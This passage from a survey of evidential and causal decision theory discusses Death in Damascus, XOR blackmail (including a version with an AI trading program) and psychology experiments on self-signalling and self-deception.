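A critic can object that reaching the resting point does not settle what to do. Both acts are equally good there, so Mary may shoot, although Egan wanted to show that shooting is irrational. Schwarz mentions the idea that in unstable problems the theory should mainly recommend a state of decision or indecision, not an act. Joyce accepts something like this. He thinks Mary can choose either act once she has reached the resting point, so Egan is wrong to think that only refraining is rational.

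Joyce tries to explain part of Egan's intuition by saying that Mary will lean toward refraining at the resting point, since her probability of shooting is 40%. But this figure comes from constrained updating, and with free updating she leans toward shooting by 60% to 40%. The explanation works better if missing is worse, as in Joyce (2012), where the value of a miss is −30. With the same population figures, the acts then balance when p is 0.25, and Mary is 20% likely to shoot under free updating and 25% likely under constrained updating. Even so, her leaning gives her no reason to refrain, because she calculates that the two acts are equally good.

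Mary's choice may also give her new evidence. If the lesion affects how people break ties, then as soon as she picks shooting she should be 75% confident that she has it, or 87.5% under constrained updating. She will then regret her choice. Joyce accepts this and rejects the rule against foreseeable regret for such cases, because every option would break it. That is a reasonable response to Arntzenius, but Mary still pulls the trigger when she expects to miss. Joyce can say only that Mary did not expect to miss while she was choosing.

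One of Egan's less familiar examples makes this permissiveness harder to accept. A time traveler wants to save a document believed lost in the fire at the Library of Alexandria. She can smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. History cannot be changed, and she knows the fire happened, so any attempt to prevent it will fail. But she has helpers and excellent equipment, so while she is undecided she may be confident that an attempt would succeed if she made one.

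To apply Joyce's method, suppose that preventing the fire is worth 10, failing to prevent it −10, and smuggling 0. Suppose also that if she assumes she will smuggle, she is 90% confident that an attempt at prevention would have succeeded. Let x be her probability of trying to prevent the fire. The two acts have equal expected value when 0.9 · (1 − x) = 0.5, so x is about 0.44. She may then choose to try, although she is certain that she will fail if she does. A causal theorist could reply that she should hold the fire fixed when she asks what would happen if she tried, but it is not clear that causal theory allows this, because her attempt is meant to affect the fire.

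Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's cases don't refute causal theory unless Newcomb's problem already does. Arntzenius can also imagine a causal theorist insisting that Johnny should press, since pressing would be evidence that he is a psychopath but wouldn't make him one. But a causal reasoner who has decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem still thinks that is the better act, while one who has decided to press the button doesn't think pressing is better. So an answer that works for Newcomb's problem may not work here.

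### Death in Damascus

Mary's problem includes a safe option, since refraining is worth the same whether or not she has the lesion. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already discussed a case without one in 1978, based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the philosophical version, Death wrote down the appointment weeks ago, based on a very reliable prediction, and the man dies only if he is in the city Death wrote down.

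Khan studies a version in which a woman named Tereza has to pay for the journey. Survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing costs 1:

| | Appointment is in Damascus | Appointment is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

If q is her probability that Death will be in Aleppo, the causal values are

Stay: 10q

Flee: 9 · (1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q

Suppose that Death is right 99% of the time, whichever city she chooses. Given that she stays, q is 0.01, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. Given that she flees, q is 0.99, so staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. Neither act is ratifiable. Evidential theory compares the 0.1 for staying in the first case with the −0.9 for fleeing in the second. It recommends staying, because she should expect to die in either city and staying avoids the journey.

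Causal deliberation comes to rest when the two acts have equal value, which happens when 10q = 9 − 10q, or q = 0.45. With x as her probability of fleeing,

0.99x + 0.01 · (1 − x) = 0.45, so x = 0.44/0.98 ≈ 0.449

Khan gives this probability as 0.474, which does not follow from the paper's payoffs and 99% reliability. Khan may have valued death in Aleppo at 0 instead of −1, since the acts would then have equal expected utility at q = 9/19, or about 0.474. The correction moves the resting point slightly but doesn't affect Khan's main argument.

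The resting point also depends on how reliable Death is. If Death were right only 75% of the time, Tereza would come to rest with a 40% probability of fleeing. At 55% or less, the problem would no longer be unstable. On the supposition that she stays, q would be at least 0.45, so staying would be ratifiable. The cost of the journey would at least match what she could expect to gain by fleeing.

Tossing a fair coin that Death cannot predict would be worth 4.5 to Tereza whatever Death has written, because that is the average of 10q and 9 − 10q. Its evidential value is far higher than that of staying, so evidential theory recommends tossing it if she can. Its causal value can at most equal that of the better of the two acts. In a version Paul Weirich considered, this escape fails because Death would know if the man randomized and would come for him wherever he was. Khan holds that, with a suitable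 device, fleeing with the resting probability would be the one ratifiable option. But it is ratifiable only if Death has written down Aleppo 45% of the time for people who use that device.

### Evidential deliberation about Death

In Huttegger's model of deliberation, an evidential reasoner comes to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because her act gradually stops being evidence about the prediction. Khan asks whether the same process would bring Tereza to the causal resting point. Write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and f for the same probability given that she flees. The evidential values are

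Stay: 10s

Flee: 9 − 10f

They are equal when s + f = 0.9. Staying is better when the sum is higher, and fleeing is better when it is lower. Khan pictures the possible states of Tereza's deliberation as points in a cube, with s, f and her probability of fleeing along the three edges. The points where s + f = 0.9 then form a flat surface, which Khan calls the *plane of indifference*. For other payoffs of this kind, the two probabilities must add up to

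1 − (cost of fleeing)/(value of survival − value of death)

A more expensive journey therefore lowers the sum and leaves fewer states in which she would flee.

Tereza starts with s = 0.01 and f = 0.99, and in Huttegger's model the two probabilities move toward each other until they meet. Huttegger does not specify where. In Newcomb's problem it makes no difference, because the better act there depends only on the *gap* between two such probabilities, which closes wherever they meet. Tereza's values depend on a *sum*, which may rise, fall or stay the same as the gap closes:

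| How the probabilities meet | Both end at | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and f move equally | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| s rises to match f | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| f falls to match s | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

She ends up certain of staying in the first two cases and certain of fleeing in the last. Khan thinks it most plausible that both probabilities move by the same amount, because Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. This is the shortest path to the point where her act gives no evidence. The sum of the two probabilities then never changes, so their starting values determine what she does. With Khan's figures the sum is 1, and she stays. If Death were worse at foreseeing flight, so that f started at 0.8 and s at 0.05, both would end at 0.425. Fleeing would then be worth 4.75 and staying 4.25, so she would flee.

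Neither result matches the causal resting point, where her probability of fleeing is 0.449. On the shortest path, she can end there only if she starts with exactly that probability and with s and f adding up to 0.9, so deliberation changes nothing. On other paths, her probability of fleeing and her two conditional probabilities would have to reach the right values at the same moment. Khan concludes that agreement between the two theories looks forced here, although it was easy to get in Newcomb's problem.

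Agreement is easier to reach if Tereza's leaning remains evidence about Death after her act has stopped being evidence. In the model, she can end up certain that she will stay and still think there is an even chance that Death is in Aleppo. This is strange if she considers Death a reliable predictor, because a predictor who foresaw that she would stay would have written down Damascus. An agent in Newcomb's problem can correct a similar oddity in her beliefs without changing her choice, but if Tereza corrects hers and comes to expect Death in Damascus, fleeing becomes better than staying.

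Suppose she revises her opinion about Death's appointment whenever her leaning changes, and that her leaning screens off her act, so that the act gives her no further evidence about the appointment. Both s and f then equal 0.01 + 0.98x at every stage, so the evidential values match the causal ones, and she settles at 0.449. This is the tickle defense with a changing leaning in place of the urge. It differs from Huttegger's model, in which s and f do not depend on how likely she thinks she is to flee. It also requires her to believe that she knows everything about herself that Death used to make the prediction.

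### An evidential rule with equal credences

*Egan and Agents* proposes a different way for evidential theory to handle both kinds of counterexample. Unmodified evidential theory already gives the intuitive answer about the psychopath button, but it wrongly recommends that Coco, whose craving for chocolate comes from a state that also causes migraine, give up chocolate. The proposal keeps the evidential formula but changes the credences used in it. When a hidden factor is causally independent of the acts, the agent should pretend, for this decision only, that its probability is the same whichever act she chooses. By default, that probability is the average of her actual conditional credences.

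In the paper's example, Coco is 90% confident of being in the pre-migrainous state if he eats chocolate and 20% confident if he doesn't. He evaluates both acts using a 55% probability of being in that state. Migraine is worth −100 and the pleasure of chocolate 1, so eating has a value of −54 and abstaining −55. He should eat the chocolate. Paul is 90% confident of being a psychopath if he presses the button and 20% confident if he doesn't. For him, dying is worth −100, killing all the psychopaths and surviving is worth 20, and being a psychopath is worth −10. Using 55% for both acts, pressing has a value of −51.5 and not pressing −5.5, so he should not press. Paul's dislike of being a psychopath lowers both values equally, as migraine does for Coco, but the danger of dying lowers only the value of pressing.

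The rule gives the intuitive answers in these two cases, but not for Mary with Joyce's figures. The average of 0.75 and 0.125 is 0.4375, which gives shooting a value of 1.25. This makes shooting better than refraining, which Egan considers irrational. For Tereza, the average is 0.5, and the rule recommends staying. Khan's shortest path gives the same result, because probabilities that move toward each other by equal amounts meet at their average.

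*Egan and Agents* allows an agent to give more weight to the higher credence if underestimating the danger could be disastrous. Paul could use 90% for both acts, since his possible loss is much greater than his possible gain. Mary has less reason to do this, because a miss is as bad as a hit is good. Refraining comes out better for her only if she gives the higher credence more than 60% of the weight. Her probability of shooting is also 60% at the resting point under free updating, because in both cases 60% is the weight on 0.75 that brings her probability of having the lesion to one half.

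## The blackmail letter: evidence that self-knowledge does not remove

Defenders of evidential theory often expect its conflict with causal theory to fade as an agent learns more about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, accept that self-knowledge resolves the conflict in the smoking lesion case. They also think the case is unfair to evidential theory, because in a population of evidential reasoners nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be a sign of the lesion. They recommend that philosophers replace the smoking lesion with another case, in which they argue that an evidential reasoner goes wrong even with perfect self-knowledge.

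### The letter

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy, honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. In the letter, the predictor explains this rule and asks for the money. She receives it and has to decide whether to pay.

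The case is known as XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In a wiki entry on the *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor did not bring the termites and makes no threat.

Given the letter, she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses. The evidential values are therefore −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying does not affect whether the house already has termites.

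To see who gets a letter, take 1,000 homeowners. As in the example that Melas Kyriazi (2023) gives in *XOR Blackmail*, the chance of termites is 10% and the chance of paying is one half:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 50 owners, no letter | 450 owners, letter |
| Would refuse | 50 owners, letter | 450 owners, no letter |

Termites are equally common among payers and refusers, so being willing to pay prevents no infestations. It costs an owner $900 on average, because payers lose an average of $100,900 and refusers lose $100,000. Yudkowsky points out in his entry that, for a refuser, the letter is a free warning about termites.

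The argument also works with a fallible predictor. If the prediction is right for 90% of the owners in each of the four groups, letters go to 405 payers without termites, 5 payers with termites, 45 refusers with termites and 45 refusers without termites. Paying then has an evidential value of about −$13,200, and refusing has one of −$500,000.

### A common effect instead of a common cause

Unlike in the smoking lesion case, the infestation and the payment in the termite case have no common cause. Before any letter arrives, learning that an owner would pay gives no information about whether her house has termites. But the termites and her policy on paying both affect whether she gets a letter, and Melas Kyriazi draws the case as a network with an arrow from each to the letter.

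Independent causes of the same effect usually become correlated when we look only at cases where the effect occurred. Suppose a lamp goes out only if its bulb or its fuse fails. If the lamp is out and the bulb is intact, we can infer that the fuse has failed, even though bulbs and fuses fail independently. Statisticians call this selection on a common effect and distinguish it from confounding.

The difference matters for the tickle defense. An agent can break a confounded link by learning something more, such as whether she feels an urge. In the termite case, what she already knows creates the link, and she cannot unlearn that the letter came. Knowing her inclination I doesn't help either, because the predictor is right about her final act. As long as she might still do either, then for both inclinations

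P(termites | pays, I, letter) = 0

P(termites | refuses, I, letter) = 1

A strong leaning toward paying is good news about the house, but refusing would still prove that it has termites.

The tickle defense would work if the predictor foresaw only the owner's inclination on opening the letter. An owner who found herself leaning toward paying could then conclude that she had no termites, and keep her $1,000. So selection on a common effect defeats the defense only if the prediction also tracks the final act, as in the version of Newcomb's problem that the defense could not handle.

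Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratifiability does not help the evidential reasoner, who pays even if she knows that she will. On Jeffrey's definition they are right, provided that the predictor foresees accidents. Suppose she has decided to pay but something stops her. The predictor knew that she would not pay, so she must have termites. Paying therefore still looks best given that she has decided to pay, and by the same reasoning refusing does not look best given that she has decided to refuse. If the predictor foresees only decisions, the result is reversed. Once she has decided to pay, her house is sound even if the payment fails, so she would be $1,000 better off not paying. Skyrms's definition does not treat slips as evidence, so it favors refusing in both versions.

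### Different reasons for refusing

The intent-conditioned rule also tells her to refuse. Once the letter has come, every recipient would be $1,000 better off refusing than paying, whatever the state of her house. Suppose that 80% of the recipients who lean toward paying do pay. The other 20% refuse, so they have termites. A recipient with this leaning has these values:

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
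| Evidential value, given the leaning | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Intent-conditioned value | −$201,000 | −$200,000 |

The rule applies the same 20% chance of termites to both acts, as causal theory does if her credences match these frequencies.

The figure of −$201,000 includes people who pay although they have termites, which cannot happen if the predictor is infallible. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about causal theory. A causal reasoner who has termites and refuses to pay believes that, had he paid, he would still have received the letter and still had termites. The letter would then have been false, although the predictor is never wrong. They think he is right to refuse, but that imagining alternatives this way leads to bad choices in other problems.

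Their own proposal, functional decision theory, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has also worked out. The agent asks which output would have the best results. If her procedure's output is "pay", the letter comes only when the house is sound, and she loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the letter comes only when there are termites. The chance of termites is 10% either way, so her average loss is $100,900 if she pays and $100,000 if she refuses, and she refuses. She would say that if she had paid, the letter would not have come. Functional decision theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction there also depends on the agent's decision procedure. Someone can therefore think it foolish to pay when the letter comes without being committed to taking both boxes.

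### An earlier letter to a trading program

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) had already described a version with larger sums. An AI system that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system from its source code finds out whether there is a scandal, then follows the predictor's rule and asks for $100 million. By evidential theory the system should pay, since it expects to lose $100 million if it does and $150 million if it doesn't. A system that always pays loses an average of $99.6 million in payments, while the expected cost of the scandal is only $600,000.

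In this version, evidential theory recommends paying only if the researcher is right about 99.8% of the time. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, refusing would leave the system only 28% confident of a scandal, with an expected loss of about $43 million, so it would refuse. The termite case is harder for an evidentialist to dismiss as far-fetched, because the payment is so small compared with the damage.

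Fallenstein's forum post *Exploiting EDT* (2014) explains why the two looked for such a case. An AI system would know its own utility function, so it could use the tickle defense in the smoking lesion case. In the comments, Abram Demski tried to apply the same defense to the letter. He argued that a system that knows it is the kind that pays should assume the researcher predicted payment, even when it considers refusing. Refusing would then give no evidence of a scandal and would save $100 million.

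Demski then rejected this argument. If the system supposes that it refuses, it will more plausibly conclude that its reasons for paying did not persuade it and that the researcher foresaw this. Demski also considered a program designed to take a different action whenever it can prove which action it is about to take. This program cannot be sure that it will pay, but it knows that the prediction is correct, so it pays.

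Being nearly certain of one's act can even create misleading evidence. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so she expects to lose $900 overall if she takes it. Under evidential theory, she should take the $1, which confirms her belief about herself.

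### Whether the recipient should pay

An evidentialist can reply that averages over all homeowners are irrelevant to someone who has the letter. Of the 500 people who receive the letter, the 450 who pay lose $1,000 each, and the 50 who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. The recipient knows she is one of the 500 and should use everything she knows. If she pays, she will find she has no termites.

All of this is true, but payers do so well among the recipients only because the 50 payers with termites got no letter. Before the letter arrives, paying counts as a loss even under evidential theory. Demski observed that a system that knew about the scheme would block the researcher's messages. In the termite case, evidential theory implies that an owner who expects to pay should be willing to spend up to $900 to keep the letter from reaching her, but should pay $1,000 once it arrives.

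This change of mind is not decisive, because causal theory has a similar problem. In reply to Demski, Fallenstein noted that a causal reasoner who expected to face Newcomb's problem would, before the prediction, buy a potion that left her unable to lift more than one box. Causal reasoners are open to extortion too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who sets a program to publish damaging secrets unless the victim sends $1,000, and who targets only people who will pay. Causal and evidential theory both recommend paying. In that case, though, paying prevents publication, while the homeowner's $1,000 buys only good news. Lewis's complaint about managing the news therefore applies more clearly to the homeowner. The evidentialist's reply that the news is reliable does not answer the complaint, because reliability is a reason to pay only if one already accepts the evidential formula.

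Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, offers evidentialists a different response. If the predictor works by simulating the recipient, she cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. The letter she is reading may then be simulated too, so it doesn't prove that the predictor sent a real one.

Whether she should now refuse depends on how she reasons about whether she is real or simulated. Suppose that the predictor simulates all 1,000 owners, and that she cares about the real house either way. Someone reads the letter in every case, if only in the simulation. If she learns only this from reading it, her probability of termites stays at 10% whatever she does, and she refuses. But she might treat every reading, real or simulated, as equally likely to be hers. If all owners pay, there are 1,900 readings, and 100 of them concern a house with termites. If all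 refuse, there are 1,100 readings, and 200 do. Her probability of termites is then about 5% if she pays and 18% if she refuses, so she still pays.

### Paying for news without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein think the letter supports Lewis's complaint, but they prefer a case with no exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John later or release him. In each of two rounds, he sees a red or a green light. The light is red with 90% probability if he faces torture and 10% if he doesn't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

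John sees a red light. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and his own earlier payment may have produced the light. Paying therefore makes the red light weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim, in random order, to avoid a dispute about how people should reason when they might have the same experience twice. The probability of torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and about 87% if he does. Under evidential theory, he should pay if he dreads torture enough, while under causal and functional theory he should not pay.

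John cannot defend paying by pointing to better results, because payers face torture exactly as often as nonpayers. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem do have this defense, since they end up rich. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that no tickle can help John, because the evidence comes from his choice, not from any belief or desire that precedes it. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they reject such requirements, partly because these sometimes rule out every option.

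Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, objects to something else, which is that evidential theory lets an agent choose what it will require of her. Sue may take box A or box B, one of which contains $100. Before choosing, she may look at either a red or a green switch. A reliable predictor has forecast her choice and used coin tosses to place the money and set the switches. There are four equally likely arrangements for each forecast:

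| Forecast | Money in A | Money in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sue takes A | both switches on; only green on | only green on; both off |
| Sue takes B | only red on; both off | both on; only red on |

The money is equally likely to be in either box, whatever the forecast. But the switches depend on both the forecast and the money, so seeing one has the same effect as receiving the letter. It makes her choice evidence about where the money is:

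| What Sue sees | Evidential value of A | Evidential value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | $100 | $67 |
| Red off | $33 | $0 |
| Green on | $67 | $100 |
| Green off | $0 | $33 |

Sue knows in advance that evidential theory will require her to take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green one, whatever she sees. Taking either box at once and looking at either switch first are all worth $50, so the theory permits her to choose the switch that leads to the requirement she would like. Wells calls this managing the theory's "own requirements". A causal reasoner who is equally unsure which box she will take regards the boxes as equally good whatever she sees. If she is already confident of taking one box, looking at a switch can change what causal theory requires, but she cannot be certain beforehand which way.

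Wells concedes that there is no general proof that a sound theory must rule this out. An evidentialist might accept it as harmless, since Sue expects $50 whichever switch she looks at. The homeowner's case is harder to accept, because she pays $1,000 without making her house any safer.

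## Experiments with people: cold water and recorded intentions

The homeowner who pays the $1,000 gets good news about her house but changes nothing in it. Psychologists have tested whether people act just to get good news like this, and whether they notice when they do. The results matter for the tickle defense, which assumes that an agent knows what motivates her.

### Cold water and a healthy heart

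In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. Dean (2023) reports in *Self-Deception In Psychology* that they lasted only 30 or 40 seconds. The students then rode an exercise bike and heard a short lecture about two types of heart, one associated with heart disease and early death, the other with a long, healthy life. The researchers told half the students that people with the healthy type tolerate cold water better after exercise, and the other half that they tolerate it worse. The researchers had invented the heart types and their link to cold tolerance. Everyone then put an arm back in the water.

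Holding out longer cannot change the type of heart one was born with, yet the students' tolerance shifted toward what they took to be the sign of a healthy heart. Those who thought that higher tolerance was good news kept their arms in the cold water longer than before, and those who thought it was bad news took them out sooner. Both groups had done the same exercise and the same first trial, so neither explains why they moved in opposite directions. Suggestion might explain it, since a student who assumes that her heart is healthy, and who has heard that healthy people feel the cold less after exercise, may really feel it less.

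Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they had deliberately changed how long they held out. Dean reports that 29 denied it and 9 admitted it, although many of the 9 blamed a change in the water's temperature. About 60% of those who denied it believed they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it. This is weak evidence because one group had only nine people. If admitting it were unrelated to what students believed about their hearts, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur about one time in twenty.

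In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her voting would induce like-minded people to vote too. More students said they would vote under that theory, although a single vote had the same causal effect under both. The setup resembles Ahmed's prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice's choice is evidence of what Bob will do. The voting experiment recorded what students said they would do, whereas students in the cold water experiment put up with real discomfort.

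### Does knowing the motive cancel the good news?

In the terms used for the smoking lesion, the heart type is the hidden cause, and the wish for a good result is a candidate for the tickle. If the wish alone determines how long a student holds out, it screens off her tolerance from her heart type, and if she knows this, she should infer nothing about her heart type from her performance. Tversky drew a similar conclusion in a Stanford University News Service press release, saying that people must deny to themselves that they tried to influence the test before they can infer that they are in better health.

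The nine who admitted trying fit this account only roughly. If knowing the motive merely canceled the good news, they should have returned to their earlier beliefs, but 20% looks more pessimistic than that. The students also decided for themselves whether to admit trying, and someone already worried about her heart may have been readier to admit it. To test whether awareness removes the good news, an experimenter would have to make a random half of the students aware of their motive before the second trial.

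Pessimism would make sense if effort helps but does not fully determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the students have healthy hearts and that higher tolerance is the healthy sign. If nobody tries to influence the test, tolerance rises in 75% of the students with healthy hearts and 25% of the others. If everyone tries, it rises in 90% and 70%:

| | Chance of a healthy heart if tolerance rises | Chance of a healthy heart if it does not |
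|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 75% | 25% |
| Everybody tries | 56% | 25% |

Effort makes a good result much less informative but leaves a bad result just as discouraging. The Stanford release reports that Quattrone and Tversky made a similar comparison in 1985, using the example of Calvinists. Calvinists believed that God had chosen at birth who would be saved, so good works could only be a sign of having been chosen, and a single sinful deed was enough to show that one had not been.

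Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, build this asymmetry into a model. *Self-signaling* means choosing an act partly for what it will reveal about oneself. Let θ be a personal characteristic that introspection cannot reach, x the act, u(x, θ) the ordinary satisfaction from the act, and v(θ) how pleasant it would be to learn θ. Leaving out a constant, the person maximizes

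u(x, θ) + λ · Σ v(θ) · p(θ | x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. The second term is the value of the news in the act, and λ is the weight she gives it. With λ = 0 she ignores the news altogether.

The model allows two ways of calculating p(θ | x). Under the *face-value* rule, the agent interprets her act as if she had chosen it only for its ordinary satisfaction, so she fully believes the good news. Under the *rational* rule, she knows that she also acts for the sake of the news, so she discounts it, but she may keep producing it anyway. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a doctoral student who says she will finish her dissertation on time. Saying this may reassure nobody, including herself, but saying the opposite would be convincing evidence that she won't finish.

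In this model, the doctoral student's act is evidence because it depends on what she believes deep down about her prospects, as well as on her motive. She cannot observe that belief directly, so she can know that she wants good news and still treat the act as a sign. This seems to contradict the tickle defense, but to screen off the act, she would need to know the deep belief as well as the motive.

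The choice to *try* is easier for an evidential reasoner. In the cold-water example, if people with either type of heart are equally likely to decide to try, her decision is no evidence about which type she has, just as in Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen about the lesion. Her chance of a healthy heart is then 50% whether or not she decides to try, and trying hurts. Under evidential theory, she should therefore not try, provided that if she did, she would remember it when she saw the result.

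### What the deniers knew

Lewis objected that the tickle defense leaves out agents who cannot read their own desires. If the 29 deniers were sincere, about three quarters of the students failed to notice something similar about themselves. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many deniers believed both that they had tried to shift their tolerance and that they had not, but were unaware of the first belief.

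Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, accepts that most deniers were sincere and that they did try, but argues that they need not have believed, even unconsciously, that they were trying. Their desire for a healthy heart and their belief that a shift in tolerance would be evidence of one are enough to explain their behavior. Mele compares them to Ann, who enrolls in law school because she wants her parents' love. She knows she wants it, but thinks she is enrolling only because she would like to be a lawyer. Mele also endorses Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion that the students' motive was easy to miss because most people believe they cannot control their pain threshold, so a change in it does not feel deliberate.

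If Mele is right, the deniers are a real example of Horwich's objection to Eells. Presumably all 38 students knew that they wanted a healthy heart, and in that sense each of them had the metatickle. But the deniers did not know that this desire had kept their arms in the water or made them pull out early. Someone who believes her desire did not influence her performance will still read the performance as a sign of her heart type.

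### Paying for false good news

Students in the cold-water study had to bear only some extra discomfort to show the healthy sign, and none if that sign was low tolerance. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested whether people would also give up money. They showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters and asked whether each looked more male or more female. Students who knew some Korean could not take part. Each answer earned two cents if it agreed with the majority of an earlier group. The students then went through the same characters in a new order, guessing the sex of each character before it appeared and classifying it once they saw it, again for two cents per correct answer. They did not learn their scores until the end.

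A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a female-looking character can call it male. This makes her guess feel right without affecting its accuracy, and it will probably cost her two cents. To vary the temptation to do this, the researchers offered a $40 bonus to the top three students in each of two groups. Students in one group competed on the accuracy of their classifications, and those in the other on the accuracy of their blind guesses.

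People also change their minds at random, so the researchers compared changes from the first classification that made the blind guess look right with changes that made it look wrong.

| Bonus for | Changed so that the guess looked right | Changed so that the guess looked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifications | 18.3% of trials | 11.7% | 6.6 points |
| Accurate guesses | 23.4% of trials | 8.6% | 14.8 points |

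A guess could influence what people see even if they have no wish to be right. That would explain a difference within each group, but not why the difference was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on guessing. Perhaps the bonus made students think harder about their guesses, but wishful classification is at least as good an explanation.

The model predicts how strong the wish has to be. Let a be the value of a correct guess and c that of a correct classification. Take a student who guessed "male" and is certain, deep down, that the character is female. Calling it male loses her c. If she fully understands her own motive and would call every such character male, she learns nothing from doing so and stays 50% confident of her guess. Calling it female would prove the guess wrong. The difference in news is worth λ · a · 0.5, so she calls it male whenever λ is greater than 2c/a. Since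 she never calls it female in this case, Bayes' theorem does not determine what that answer would show, and Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have to assume that it would be conclusive.

The students' confidence ratings suggest that awareness matters. Confidence rose most among students who skewed their classifications a moderate amount, and less among those who did so more often. The researchers presume that the moderate group was unaware of doing so, which fits the model, but confidence ratings do not directly show what the students noticed.

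### Choices as interventions

Other experiments suggest that people usually reason about their choices much as causal decision theory recommends. In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) propose that people deliberate by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. An event that someone brings about by intervening is not evidence of its usual causes. The philosopher Kent Bach gave an example at the colloquium described in the Stanford release. Researchers had found that balding men have more heart disease, and male hormones may cause both. A man who sees using a hair treatment as an intervention will not expect it to protect his heart, though Bach suspected that some men might start using one anyway.

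*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments testing the proposal. In two of them, participants read about a choice and its causal background, and based their decisions on what caused what in the story rather than on how strongly the acts and outcomes were correlated. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly. People who reason this way would tell Susan to smoke. Hagmayer and Meder later studied repeated decisions and found that participants' choices closely followed their causal beliefs, which they revised as they saw the results.

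The cold-water students behaved differently. They produced a sign, and most of the deniers then believed it. Hagmayer and Sloman recognize the conflict and discuss self-deception as a case of faulty causal inference. In the talk abstract *Causal Models and Intervention in Counterfactual Reasoning, Decision Making, and Judgment*, Sloman (2016) claims more cautiously that people "sometimes" treat choice as an intervention, and takes this to support causal over evidential theories. This can support causal theories only as descriptions of how people choose. An evidentialist could say that Hagmayer and Sloman's participants reasoned badly, just as a causal theorist can say it of the cold-water students.

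The two results may differ because of how easily people can tell what they have done. Someone who picks an option in a story knows that she picked it, but it is harder to tell how much of an extra ten seconds in cold water was deliberate. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this idea in four experiments. Participants tracked dots on a screen as quickly as they could, after learning that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed used vague terms, but not when it gave exact values. This counts against explaining the cold-water result by suggestion alone, because an expectation of being fast or slow should have an effect whatever form the feedback takes.

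*Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), a later paper on the same problem, proposes that people divide their belief between two explanations of what they did: they chose it freely, or something outside their control produced it. In the invented cold-water example, a rise in tolerance that nobody influenced means a 75% chance of a healthy heart, while a rise that the student simply chose leaves the chance at 50%. If she gives the uncontrolled explanation a weight of 0.6, her confidence is

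0.6 · 75% + 0.4 · 50% = 65%

She can make the same ten seconds look like better news by giving more weight to the uncontrolled explanation. In the paper's first experiment, women changed how much pain they tolerated when it was supposedly a sign of how good their skin would be, but their ratings of their own effort changed in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a search for hidden pictures that supposedly measured self-control.

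These findings are a problem for anyone who wants to use an inclination as evidence. A student's tolerance for cold water is informative if it is what she would have shown without being told what it meant. Similarly, Pearl's students should rely on the inclination they had before they read the results. People who can change their belief about whether they acted deliberately may mistake a performance they produced for the inclination they started with.

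### Recording what people intend

The gambler in the rigged casino has the simpler task of noticing which machine he is about to play. Andrew Forney, who helped develop the regret decision criterion for such cases, calls its use *intent-specific decision-making* in his dissertation, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*. The dissertation supports the method with both simulations and experiments on human subjects, and applies it to clinical trial design.

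This method asks less of people than the tickle defense does. A player has to report *which* option she is about to choose, and she can be right about that while having no idea why. Her reports don't have to be perfect either. Suppose that one report in five in the greedy casino is no better than a coin toss. Going against a random report wins 30% of the time, the same as playing a random machine, so players who always go against their reports win

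0.8 · 45% + 0.2 · 30% = 42%

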